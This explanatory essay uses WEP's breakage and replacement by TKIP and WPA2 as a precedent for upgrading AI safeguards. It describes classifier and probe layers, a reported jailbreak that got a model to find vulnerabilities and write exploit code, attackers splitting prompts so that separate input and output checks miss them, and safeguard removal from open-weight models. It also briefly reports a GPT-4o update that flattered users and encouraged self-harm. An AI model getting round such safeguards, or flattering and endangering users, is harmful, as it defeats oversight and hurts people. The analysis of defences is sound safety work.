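# WEP's failure and replacement by WPA2 as a precedent for upgrading broken safeguards in deployed AI systems

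## What was WEP, and what are the safeguards on AI models?

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi. It was part of the original Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11, ratified in 1997, and manufacturers built it into their wireless equipment. In 2000 and 2001, researchers showed that it failed to protect the networks that relied on it. A sound successor, WPA2, arrived in June 2004, but WEP was still the most common protection in surveys of wireless networks in 2006 and 2007, and a few networks still used it in 2022.

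Companies that develop AI models face a similar task. They add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and outsiders keep finding ways around them. How useful the Wi-Fi history is as a guide depends on what each kind of protection does and who can change it.

### A radio network with one key

In a home or office Wi-Fi network, laptops and phones, called clients, connect by radio to an access point, which is usually wired to the internet. Anyone within range can receive the radio signals, and anyone with a transmitter can also send them, whereas an eavesdropper on a wired network has to reach the cable.

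The designers of Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) wanted to make wireless networks nearly as secure as wired ones. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) divides this aim into three goals: preventing casual eavesdropping, keeping strangers off the network, and stopping anyone from tampering with messages in transit. WEP protects only the radio link. The access point decrypts whatever it receives and passes it on unencrypted, unless another program has encrypted it separately (van Oorschot, *Wireless LAN Security*, 2021).

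WEP depended on a secret key that the access point and clients shared, and someone had to enter it by hand on every device. The standard left key distribution to whoever ran the network, and Borisov and colleagues reported that most installations used a single key for everyone. Changing it meant reconfiguring every user's machine, so the researchers expected months or longer to pass between changes. Encryption was also off by default under the specification, so some owners had to be persuaded to use WEP at all.

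### How WEP encrypts a packet

Computers send data over a network in packets. To protect one packet with WEP, the sending device goes through five steps:

1. It computes a checksum, a 32-bit number derived from the data by a standard formula called CRC-32, and attaches it to the end of the data.
2. It picks an initialization vector (IV), a 24-bit number, and joins it to the front of the shared key.
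3. It feeds the joined number into RC4, a cipher that turns a short key into a long run of random-looking bits called a keystream.
4. It combines the keystream with the data and checksum, bit by bit, using an operation called XOR.
5. It transmits the result, with the IV in front of it in clear.

In symbols, with *M* for the message, *c(M)* for its checksum, *v* for the IV and *k* for the shared key, the encrypted part of the packet is

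*C* = ⟨*M*, *c(M)*⟩ ⊕ RC4(*v*, *k*)

where ⊕ stands for XOR.

RC4 works on a hidden list of the numbers from 0 to 255. The key determines how the cipher first shuffles the list. It then shuffles the list a little more at each step and outputs one of the numbers as the next eight bits of keystream. Two devices that start from the same key get the same keystream. The output is supposed to look random to anyone without the key.

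XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Take the letter W, which computers commonly store as 01010111, and suppose that the next eight bits of keystream are 10110010:

| | |
|---|---|
| Data (the letter W) | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| Keystream | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Transmitted | 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 |

The receiving device reads the IV from the front of the packet, joins it to its own copy of the shared key and runs RC4 to get the same keystream. XORing 11100101 with 10110010 gives 01010111, the letter W again, because XORing with the same bit twice restores the original. An eavesdropper who sees only 11100101 learns nothing about the original byte, because any of the 256 possible bytes would encrypt to 11100101 under some keystream.

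That argument holds only while the keystream stays secret and never repeats. Two packets encrypted with the same keystream reveal information about each other. The shared key rarely changes, so every packet would get the same keystream if the IV did not vary it. There are 2²⁴ possible IVs, a little under 17 million. The standard recommended a new IV for each packet but did not require it.

After decrypting a packet, the receiver recomputes the checksum from the data and discards the packet if the result differs from the checksum sent with it. This works well for catching radio interference but poorly for catching deliberate forgery, because the formula is public and doesn't use the secret key. Relying on this checksum proved to be one of WEP's faults.

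The WEP standard specified a 40-bit key because the US government restricted exports of stronger cryptography when the committee was drafting it. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys, few enough that Borisov and colleagues thought people with fairly modest computers could try them all. Several manufacturers therefore sold a "128-bit" version, which combined a 104-bit secret key with a 24-bit IV that every packet carries unencrypted. The longer key made exhaustive guessing impractical, but Borisov and colleagues judged this version insecure too, because other attacks don't require guessing the key.

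### Layers of protection on an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer sets these numbers by training the model on a large amount of text. The model can learn things that its developer does not want everyone to know, for instance about biological weapons or breaking into computers. Users who want this knowledge anyway look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have prevented. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a prohibited area.

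Developers rely on more than one barrier against this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for independent layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind those chatbots, both use the term for their own practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies it to the whole life of a model, from research to public release.

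The innermost layer is refusal training. After a model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safety staff working with the teams that do this training, and sometimes changing the reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. The refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned, so it can't be swapped out as a separate part. It can still have some flexibility. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to be able to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

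Most safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that check an exchange while it is happening and can block it. An input classifier examines what the user sends, an output classifier examines what the model writes back, and an exchange classifier examines both together. A linear probe needs less computing than any of these because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a system for Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more computing. The system needed less than a fortieth of the extra computing required to run a full exchange classifier on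 all traffic.

Classifiers miss some dangerous exchanges, and they also block some harmless requests, an error called a false refusal. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a test where it could not block anything. Anthropic accepts some false refusals deliberately. It set the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

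In the outermost layer, Anthropic's safeguards staff investigate patterns of violations and can warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account. They also use software that summarizes many separate conversations, because some misuse, such as an automated propaganda campaign, is visible only when conversations are viewed together. Much of this work happens after a model has answered, so it limits repeated misuse better than it prevents a single bad answer.

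A developer can change the outer layers without changing the model inside them. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, with extra ones for areas such as biology and cybersecurity on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Manufacturers of WEP devices had much less freedom to make such changes. The standard fixed the IV at 24 bits, so a device with a longer IV would not have followed the standard.

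### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can change a safeguard depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or programming interface without ever holding a copy. The provider can retrain the model, add a classifier or withdraw the model entirely, and every user gets the change whether they want it or not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

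*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever downloads a copy can run it on their own machines, alter it, and leave off any classifiers supplied with it. The developer sees no user accounts, so it cannot ban anyone. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards.

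The developer also cannot take a release back. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies. It can publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues note that such a fix works only if the people building on the model choose to adopt it, which is not guaranteed. This is much closer to the position of a company that had sold a million access points with WEP built in.

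The same model can fall on both sides of this line. A cloud company may host an open-weight model behind its own classifiers, while other people run the same weights at home without any. So it makes more sense to ask who controls a given copy than which model it is.

### Patch and replacement

When a protection fails, whoever controls a copy of a model, or a device, can either patch it to block a known attack, leaving the design in place, or replace the design. WEP's 104-bit keys were a patch, since they stopped exhaustive guessing but left the IV, the checksum and the use of RC4 unchanged. WPA2 was a replacement, with a different cipher and a new protocol around it. WPA, an interim scheme between the two, added new protections around WEP so that it could run on equipment already sold.

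Anthropic's response to a jailbreak in June 2026 is a clear example of a patch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests suggested that the risk was small, since weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier against the behaviour, and reported that this blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false refusals during routine coding. The figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block one that nobody has reported yet.

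The exchange classifier is closer to a replacement. Anthropic's earlier system checked inputs and outputs separately, and attackers had learned to write prompts for which neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with a single classifier that judges each answer in light of the question. They used their standard input classifier without training it specially for this task. People hired to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old one and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, roughly half the rate. The new rate is based on only two weaknesses, and the systems guarded different models, though the researchers doubt that the difference in models mattered much. The new design also cost about 50% more to run, until they found cheaper ways to do it.

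Even a replacement of this kind offers less protection than WPA2 did. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a better design makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out without ending them.

A better design also protects nobody until it reaches the installed base, which is all the devices or model copies in use, old and new. Engineers had a sound replacement for WEP in 2004, but many networks went without it for years afterwards. Once people know that a widely used protection fails, what determines how fast they replace it everywhere?

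## How was WEP broken, and why did the patches not hold?

Researchers published attacks on WEP between 2000 and 2007, and manufacturers responded to most of them with a patch. Patching looked reasonable for several years because each attack seemed to need more patience or skill than most intruders had.

### Too few IVs

In October 2000 Jesse Walker of Intel told the IEEE committee behind the Wi-Fi standard about many of WEP's failings, according to Farrow (2001), in *Musings*, a column for system administrators. One of them was that 24 bits are too few for the IV. When two packets use the same IV and the same shared key, they also use the same keystream, which then cancels out. With *P*₁ and *P*₂ for the two packets before encryption and *C*₁ and *C*₂ for what the devices transmit,

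*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

In the earlier example, the keystream byte 10110010 turned the letter W into 11100101. If the same keystream byte later encrypts the letter i (01101001), the device transmits 11011011. XORing the two transmitted bytes gives 00111110, and so does XORing W with i. An eavesdropper who knows that the first letter was W can therefore work out the i without learning the key. Eavesdroppers can easily get this kind of knowledge because much network traffic consists of standard headers and login prompts.

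A device that counts through all 16,777,216 IVs in order at 1,000 packets a second starts repeating them after about 4 hours and 40 minutes. Borisov and colleagues assumed a slower access point, sending about 400 large packets a second, and found that it would still run out of IVs in less than half a day.

Picking IVs at random makes the first repeat come much sooner. After *n* random choices from *N* possible values, the chance that no two match is roughly e^(−*n*²/2*N*), which falls to one half when *n* is about 1.18 × √*N*. Here √*N* is 4,096, so there is an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets, which takes less than five seconds at 1,000 packets a second. So few packets are enough because each can match any earlier one, and 4,800 packets make more than 11 million pairs.

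Using IVs in numerical order avoids early repeats only if the device doesn't restart the count. The wireless cards that Borisov and colleagues examined went back to zero every time someone inserted them into a laptop. Since everyone on a network usually shared one key, all these cards kept reusing the keystreams for the same low IVs.

According to *The Final Nail in WEP's Coffin* (Bittau, Handley and Lackey, 2006), manufacturers were not very worried about keystream reuse, because an attacker needed to know the contents of some packets, which seemed impractical, and nearly 17 million keystreams seemed too many to collect. The 104-bit keys they offered had no effect on keystream reuse, because the number of keystreams under one key depends only on the IV. Borisov and colleagues estimated that a table of every keystream would take up about 24 gigabytes, whatever the length of the key. Walker's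 October 2000 paper, *Unsafe at any key size*, had made the same point in its title.

Some products did not even protect against guessing. Long keys are tedious to type, so manufacturers let people enter a password and had software convert it into a key. Tim Newsham, a security researcher, found that one widely used converter could produce only 2²¹ different keys, about two million. Farrow reports that Newsham guessed several keys in fractions of a second in demonstrations at a 2001 security conference.

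### A checksum that anyone can compute

Borisov and colleagues announced in early 2001 that attackers could tamper with WEP packets as well as read them. WEP's checksum failed to reveal tampering because of two properties of its formula.

The formula is linear, which means that the checksum of two messages XORed together equals their two checksums XORed together:

*c*(*x* ⊕ *y*) = *c*(*x*) ⊕ *c*(*y*)

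Encryption with XOR has a similar property, in that flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. If someone flips the last bit of the encrypted W, so that 11100101 becomes 11100100, the receiver decrypts it to 01010110, the letter V. The checksum should expose the change, but its formula is linear, so the correction it needs depends only on which bits changed. An attacker can therefore alter an encrypted packet and its encrypted checksum together without reading either, and the receiver will accept the result.

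The checksum formula also used no secret, so anyone who had learned one keystream could write a new message, compute its checksum and encrypt both. Receivers could have defended against this by rejecting any IV they had already seen. But the standard allowed IVs to repeat, so those receivers might not have worked with compliant equipment. An attacker with one keystream could therefore keep sending packets until the key changed.

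WEP's optional login check, shared key authentication, exposed a keystream. The access point sends the client a random challenge unencrypted, and the client proves that it knows the key by sending the challenge back encrypted. An eavesdropper who watches one login can XOR the two versions to recover the keystream, then pass the same check without knowing the key. The standard included a warning that clients should not reuse the IV from a login, because others might read whatever they sent with it. According to Bittau and colleagues, it omitted that an intruder could keep transmitting with that keystream indefinitely.

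The industry responded by discouraging this kind of login. Owners could instead hide the network's name or have the access point accept only devices whose hardware addresses were on a list. Bittau and colleagues call both measures trivial to get around. Devices send the name when they join and their addresses with every packet, all unencrypted, so an intruder can copy them. Arbaugh, Shankar and Wan (2001) had already concluded that every security mechanism in the access points of the time was ineffective.

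None of these patches changed the checksum. Borisov and colleagues recommended giving each device its own key and changing keys often, but they noted that their attacks on the checksum would still work. WEP lacked a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute.

Borisov and colleagues also expected people to dismiss these attacks as impractical, as the mobile phone industry had once dismissed attacks that required access to its radio signals. They thought this would be a mistake because corporate spies could afford special equipment, and because ordinary wireless cards already contained the necessary radio. Once one person had worked out how to modify a card's software, they could share the result with everyone else.

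### Recovering the key itself

The problem became much worse in August 2001, when Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir showed in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* how an eavesdropper could calculate the shared key just by collecting packets.

The flaw lies in how WEP joins the IV to the key. RC4 begins by shuffling a list of numbers, using the key's bytes in order. In WEP the first three bytes are the IV, which everyone can see, and the secret bytes follow. An eavesdropper can therefore follow the shuffling up to the first secret byte. For certain "weak" IVs, the list is then in a state where that byte has a simple relation to the first byte of keystream. The relation survives only if three particular entries in the list stay in place during the rest of the shuffling, which happens with a chance of about e⁻³, or 5%. Otherwise the first byte of keystream is effectively random and gives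 a wrong value for the secret byte.

Each clue gives the byte's correct value 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a random guess among 256 values. With 60 clues, the correct value should come up about three times and any given wrong value about 0.2 times, so the correct one usually stands out. The eavesdropper then treats this byte as known and goes on to the next one.

Longer keys did little to stop this attack because it recovers the key one byte at a time. Going from 40 bits to 104 makes an exhaustive search about 18 billion billion times longer, but an eavesdropper using this attack only has to find 13 bytes instead of five.

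Fluhrer and colleagues had not tried the method on a real network. Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin (2001), in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*, did so at AT&T Labs with the network administrator's permission, and recovered the key of a network in everyday use that had one of the longer keys. They bought a $100 wireless card and recovered a full key less than a week after deciding to look at the problem. Getting the card to record encrypted packets took longer than programming the attack, whose first simulation took under two hours to code.

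Fluhrer and colleagues had estimated that the attack would need 4 million packets. Stubblefield and colleagues needed between 5 and 6 million, which they could gather in a few hours on a partially loaded network. They then cut this to about 1 million by using more kinds of weak IV and by exploiting the fact that many keys were passwords made of ordinary letters and numbers.

The attack worked partly because WEP made each RC4 key by simply putting the public value next to the secret. Web browsers also used RC4, in a protocol called SSL, but the attack did not work there. SSL first puts the secret and the public value through a hash function, which mixes them so thoroughly that knowing one part of the input reveals nothing useful about the resulting key.

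The IEEE committee was then discussing a revised scheme, WEP2, with a 128-bit IV. This would have dealt with Walker's complaint, because no network would run out of 2¹²⁸ values. But WEP2 still placed a public IV beside a secret key, and before anyone had installed it, Fluhrer and colleagues showed that their attack worked on it too.

### "The sky is not falling"

The industry's public response was calm. *Wireless LANs Dealt New Blow* (Nobel, 2001) quotes Dennis Eaton, vice chairman of the Wireless Ethernet Compatibility Alliance, which promoted Wi-Fi for manufacturers, as saying, "The sky is not falling." IT World Canada reported in August 2001 that the alliance told companies to keep using WEP because only experts in breaking ciphers could exploit the weakness.

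This was a poor prediction, and there was already evidence against it, since Adam Stubblefield, who wrote the AT&T program, was a summer intern. AT&T's researchers kept their program to themselves, but others soon repeated the work. Before the end of 2001, two programs that recovered WEP keys were publicly available, so an intruder no longer needed to understand the attack to carry it out.

Manufacturers argued more convincingly that they had never called WEP sufficient. They advised customers to add a virtual private network (VPN), software that encrypts everything sent between a laptop and its organisation's network, which protects the traffic even if the radio link is insecure. Borisov's and Stubblefield's groups gave similar advice. This worked for organisations with technical staff, but Nobel noted that many people used the equipment as it came out of the box, with WEP switched off and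 nothing in its place.

Several manufacturers also sold improved encryption of their own. David Cohen, the alliance's chairman, acknowledged that these schemes did not work with one another, so a customer who chose one gave up the main benefit of a common standard. Cohen expected the committee to finish its overhaul of WEP by the end of 2001, but the IEEE did not ratify it until June 2004.

### Filtering the weak IVs

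The most direct patch for the August 2001 attack was to make devices skip the IVs that expose the key. Manufacturers built this into their hardware, and Lucent sold a version under the name WEPplus. The patch helped for a while, but it had several weaknesses.

Filters that skipped some IVs left fewer to use, and there were already too few. Stubblefield and colleagues had pointed this out before the filters were common. They looked for a way to choose IVs that would defeat the attack, but found that choosing them either in sequence or at random leaked the key. Some cards alternated between two IVs, which defeated the attack but reused the same keystream on every other packet.

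A filter for weak IVs protected only the packets sent by the device that had it. Everyone on a network shared one key, so one old laptop that still sent weak IVs could expose the key for everyone. WEPplus was fully effective only if both ends of every connection used it, and the owner of a network often could not ensure that.

The filters also depended on a complete list of weak IVs, which nobody had. Another researcher, David Hulton, published more of them in February 2002, and manufacturers had to write new filters. Stubblefield and colleagues had also mentioned a more revealing kind of IV, without publishing a list. With these IVs, only two entries in RC4's list have to stay in place instead of three, so the clue is right about 13% of the time (e⁻²). Some people worked out the details and used them privately, but manufacturers could not filter these IVs because they did not know which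 ones they were.

The developers of one free driver that skipped some weak IVs acknowledged that WEP was still not secure. When someone asked on a mailing list in April 2002 how safe WEP was in the driver, Malinen (2002) replied on their behalf, asking whether "It is not secure" was clear enough.

In late 2001 RSA, the company that licensed RC4, offered a software patch that came closer to fixing the cause by giving each packet its own RC4 key, according to a news report that Hettinga (2001) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list. Mixing the key properly for each packet removes the pattern that Fluhrer and colleagues had exploited, so there is no need for a list of weak IVs. But changing the key for each packet does not add a secret to the checksum.

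In 2004 someone using the name KoreK published new, more revealing IVs. About 500,000 packets were now enough in principle to find a key, but it often still took about a million because most devices filtered the older weak IVs and left an attacker with only the new ones. Bittau and colleagues judged that the filters and the discovery had roughly cancelled each other out. By 2006 they had seen no hardware that filtered the new IVs. They suspected this was because the earlier attack programs had contained a list of weak IVs that manufacturers could copy into their products, and the new programs did not.

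### Making the network talk

Most earlier attacks depended on waiting for people to use the network, but by 2004 attackers could generate traffic themselves. WEP cannot recognise a repeated packet, so an attacker can record one that makes other devices respond and send it repeatedly. Each response is a new packet with a new IV. Another technique from 2004 recovered an unknown keystream one byte at a time, with at most 256 transmissions per byte.

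WEP's remaining protection had been the time needed to collect packets, more than the number required. Bittau and colleagues tested an access point that filtered the older weak IVs, and half of the 104-bit keys in their simulations took 5 million packets or more. Stubblefield and colleagues had needed as many in their first test in 2001, so the filter had some effect. One laptop downloading a file on the local network produced about 150 packets a second, so collecting 5 million would take more than nine hours. But Bittau and colleagues could make the network produce about 1,200 a second, and they recovered half of the 104-bit keys in under 80 minutes.

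The researchers' equipment was close to ideal, with a fast connection between the access point and the computer that sent it traffic, but they thought an ordinary home broadband line could sustain the same rate.

### Changing the key before anyone can find it

The remaining patch was to change the key before an attacker could recover it, for example every few minutes if recovery took hours. This did not depend on a list of IVs. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had sold products that changed keys automatically since around the start of 2001. eWeek's *Just Grab It Out of Thin Air* reported at the time that they gave each user a new WEP key at each login. In its product literature, Cisco called unchanging WEP keys one of the biggest weaknesses of wireless networks, and said keys went unchanged because replacing them by hand was so much work.

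Some administrators tried to protect a shared key by typing it into every machine themselves and not telling the users. Borisov and colleagues knew of graduate students who had extracted such a key anyway, just to use an unsupported operating system. If each user is automatically given a separate key, there is no shared key to extract, and a stolen laptop doesn't expose everyone else.

Stubblefield and colleagues recommended giving each user a new key after about 10,000 packets, far fewer than the million their attack needed. This limit is less effective against keystream reuse. If a device picks its IVs at random, the formula above gives a 95% chance of at least one repeat within 10,000 packets, though a device that uses IVs in order would not repeat any of its own.

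Bittau, Handley and Lackey then published an attack in 2006 that made the age of the key almost irrelevant. It relies on the standard header that fills the first eight bytes of nearly every Wi-Fi packet. Because this header is predictable, an eavesdropper who captures one packet knows eight bytes of its keystream. People had long known this but thought it harmless, because a new packet needs four of those bytes for its checksum, and the other four are too few even for its header.

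The Wi-Fi standard lets a device split a packet into as many as 16 fragments. WEP encrypts each fragment separately and lets a sender use the same keystream for all of them. Sixteen fragments with four bytes of data each carry 64 bytes, which is enough for a short but complete packet. Once the access point reassembles and forwards the packet, the attacker can use its response to learn more keystream. In tests, the researchers could send any data over the network less than a minute after capturing a single packet.

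Attackers could also read other people's packets without the key. Borisov and colleagues had observed in 2001 that the access point will decrypt anything sent to it, so an attacker might make it decrypt a captured packet and forward the contents over the internet. Fragmentation made this much easier because the access point did not check that all the fragments of a packet came from the same sender. On networks with an internet connection, the attack worked immediately, so even changing the key every minute would not have prevented it.

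Each of these parts looks harmless by itself. Splitting packets is a normal way to cope with poor radio reception, and eight known bytes of keystream are not much use. Most earlier researchers had studied WEP's encryption separately from the rest of the Wi-Fi standard, and Bittau and colleagues took the result as evidence that designers need to examine the whole system together. They had reported the problem in 2003 to CERT, which coordinates responses to security flaws, but they say nobody followed it up properly.

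A year later, the key was easy to recover as well. *Breaking 104 Bit WEP in Less Than 60 Seconds* (Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin, 2007) described an attack that recovered a 104-bit key half the time with fewer than 40,000 packets and 95% of the time with 85,000. The attack built on newly discovered statistical links between RC4's keys and its output. These links hold even for randomly chosen IVs, so the filters no longer helped. An attacker could make a network produce enough packets in under a minute, and the calculation took negligible time on an ordinary computer.

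| Year | Work | Packets needed to find a 104-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Fluhrer and colleagues (estimate) | about 4 million |
| 2001 | Stubblefield and colleagues, first version | 5 to 6 million |
| 2001 | Stubblefield and colleagues, improved version | about 1 million |
| 2004 | KoreK's additional IVs | about 500,000, or 1 million where devices filtered the older weak IVs |
| 2007 | Tews and colleagues | 40,000 for a 50% chance, 85,000 for 95% |

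The number of packets needed to recover a WEP key fell by a factor of 100 between the first estimate and the 2007 figure for a 50% chance of success. This comparison slightly favors the later attack, because the early figures describe what it took to get the key, not to get it half the time. With the 2007 figure for a 95% chance, the reduction is still about 47-fold. Beck and Tews later reduced the average again in *Practical Attacks Against WEP and WPA*.

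Changing keys every 10,000 packets would have kept the traffic under each key below even the 2007 figures. It would not have stopped the 2006 attack, which needed one packet. Each patch was a reasonable answer to the attack that prompted it, but WEP had separate faults in its IV, its checksum and its use of the key, and an attacker could exploit whichever one the owner had not patched.

### Were the manufacturers wrong to wait?

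Bittau and colleagues thought that attacks dismissed as theoretical tend to come back in a stronger form, and WEP's history gave them several examples. Nobody treated Walker's warning about keystream reuse as a threat until the login check turned out to reveal keystreams. Fluhrer and colleagues made practical use of a weakness in RC4 that another researcher had noticed in 1995, before WEP existed. Their attack seemed under control until the additional IVs appeared in 2004. The 2006 attack revived keystream reuse again.

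They added that the delay had made WEP much harder to get rid of in 2006 than it would have been in 2000, "simply because there are many more networks today." They wanted people to abandon WEP and stop patching it.

The manufacturers argued that the early attacks took hours or days, and that few intruders would sit outside a building for that long. This was accurate for the attacks then known. Bittau and colleagues wrote in 2006 that only a minority of people managed to recover keys in practice, partly because of the long wait. A home network with little traffic might have taken days to produce enough packets for an attack.

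This argument leaves out how long a recovered key stayed useful. Owners rarely changed their keys, so a day of listening could give an attacker months of access. The attack could also get faster. A million packets was what the best published method needed at the time, and nothing in WEP guaranteed that later methods would need as many.

The researchers' account is also open to objection, because their list of weaknesses that later caused trouble was made in hindsight and leaves out the ones that never did. In a possible example from their own paper, two of the design errors behind the 2006 attack were also present in WPA, where nobody had yet found a way to exploit them. So a theoretical weakness doesn't always become a practical one. But by the end of August 2001 there was good reason to expect trouble with WEP, because researchers had found several unrelated faults within a year, and one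 of them already let an attacker recover the key.

Their claim that the world should have acted in 2000 is harder to accept as it stands, because there was no finished replacement. An owner who gave up WEP that year could use a VPN, which needed some expertise, or go without encryption, which was worse. The IEEE committee was also working on a new design while manufacturers shipped the patches, so manufacturers were not choosing between the two. When Stubblefield and colleagues told the committee's chair, Stuart Kerry, about their results, he replied that the group was already revising the standard's security and found such work valuable.

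This defence is much stronger for the years up to 2004 than for the years after. By 2006 a sound replacement was available and manufacturers recommended it, but some also recommended keeping WEP and changing its keys often. That advice suited customers whose equipment could not run anything newer, but it also gave customers who could have switched a reason to keep WEP.

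## How was a replacement made for equipment already sold?

The IEEE committee started work on a successor to WEP in November 2000, according to *A History of 802.11 Security*, a set of slides by Walker, the Intel engineer who had warned of WEP's failings a month earlier. The committee needed sound encryption for future devices and a way to protect the devices people already owned. There were millions of those by January 2002, according to Niels Ferguson's *Michael* (2002). Intersil, a maker of Wi-Fi chips, had asked Ferguson, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, to help with the older equipment.

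Task Group I, the part of the committee in charge, designed two protocols, and its standard, 802.11i, contains both. CCMP was the long-term replacement, designed with few concessions to WEP. TKIP was a stopgap that owners could install on old equipment until they replaced it. According to Walker's slides, the group worked on the long-term problem first, and Walker never believed the old hardware could be protected at all.

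### What old equipment could run

Owners had to be able to install TKIP as an update to a device's software or firmware (the software stored in the device's own chips). TKIP also had to leave the WEP circuitry unchanged and avoid slowing the network down much.

The second condition determined the choice of cipher. Most devices ran RC4 in a dedicated circuit that no update could alter, and encrypting in software would have been unacceptably slow, especially on access points. So TKIP had to use RC4. It also had to keep WEP's old checksum, because many of the circuits could not leave it out.

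To reach as many owners as possible, Ferguson wanted an update that changed only the radio chip. Manufacturers used only a few designs for that chip, but the laptops and access points around it had many different processors, operating systems and drivers. Using only the chip left little computing power for the update, because the chip's processor ran only about 10 million instructions a second and was also needed for other tasks.

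Access points were the hardest equipment to upgrade, because all the traffic on a network passed through them and manufacturers had to keep them cheap. Walker gives the first generation a budget of 4 million instructions a second. Ferguson puts a typical access point's processor at around 20 million, so most of its capacity presumably went on other work.

Ferguson also thought that a slow protocol would be less secure in practice because more administrators would switch it off, so a stronger but slower design could have left typical networks worse protected.

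### How TKIP works

TKIP leaves WEP running and changes what goes into it. To send a packet, a device goes through four steps:

1. It computes an integrity code called Michael from the data, the sender's and receiver's addresses and a secret key, and attaches the code to the data.
2. It takes the next number from a 48-bit counter.
3. It mixes that number with a second secret key and its own address to make a new RC4 key, for this packet only.
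4. It passes the data and the new key to the old WEP circuitry, which adds the old checksum and encrypts everything.

Both secret keys are new each time a device connects. The device and the access point start from a master secret, which comes from the network's password in a home and from a login server in a large organisation. Each sends the other a random number, and both calculate the keys from the master secret, the two random numbers and their two addresses. Two laptops with the same password therefore get different keys, and nobody has to type in new ones. Walker says that authentication led to the new security work more than WEP's flaws did, because large companies refused to install wireless networks that could not use their existing login servers.

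The counter replaces WEP's 24-bit IV. Receivers discard any packet whose number is not higher than that of the last packet they accepted, which is meant to stop attackers from recording a packet and sending it again. The counter has 2⁴⁸ values, about 281 trillion, so a device sending 1,000 packets a second would need roughly 8,900 years to use them all. WEP's IVs lasted less than five hours at that rate.

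Like RSA's patch of late 2001, the mixing step removes the pattern that the attack of August 2001 had exploited. TKIP does the mixing in two stages to reduce computation. The first uses the upper 32 bits of the counter, so a device repeats it only once every 65,536 packets. The second uses the lower 16 bits and runs for every packet. Walker estimates that the mixing takes 200 instructions per packet, or about 300,000 instructions a second on a busy network.

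### Michael and the one-minute rule

Ferguson called the integrity code "the hard problem". Cryptographers already had good message authentication codes, which WEP lacked, but these required more computation than the old devices could handle. One rival proposal, MPH, came with mathematical proofs of its security but depended on fast multiplication, which the processors in many access points couldn't do. Those access points could have used lookup tables instead, but Ferguson calculated that the tables would have taken up 400 kilobytes of memory on an access point with 200 clients.

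Michael uses only operations that a cheap processor can do quickly, such as adding, XORing and rearranging bits. It starts with a 64-bit secret key, mixes in the message four bytes at a time, and produces a 64-bit code. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the packet if the codes differ.

Michael is so simple that an attacker who alters a message in a carefully chosen way might predict how its 64-bit code will change, even though the attacker would have almost no chance of guessing the code outright. Ferguson aimed for no such alteration to succeed for more than one key in 2²⁰, about a million. This is what "20 bits of security" means, and an ordinary integrity code would have at least 80.

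Ferguson made up for the weakness by limiting how often an attacker could try to forge a packet. He proposed that devices treat a packet with a wrong Michael code as an attack, discard their keys, and allow at most one such failure a minute. In the final standard, an access point that receives two failure reports within a minute cuts off every TKIP client for a minute, after which they can reconnect with new keys.

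With *k* bits of security, a forger needs about 2^(*k*−1) attempts on average. At one attempt a minute, the expected wait is

*T* = 2^(*k*−1) minutes

| Bits of security | Average number of attempts | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | about 23 days |
| 20 | 524,288 | about a year |
| 24 | 8,388,608 | about 16 years |

Ferguson thought three weeks was too short, although it was close to the effort needed to break into a building and reach its cables. A year was enough to meet WEP's original goal of making wireless networks about as secure as wired ones. Ferguson also ran computer searches for the most promising alterations and concluded that Michael's real strength was probably nearer 30 bits. At one attempt a minute, an attacker would then wait about a thousand years on average, unless someone found a different kind of attack.

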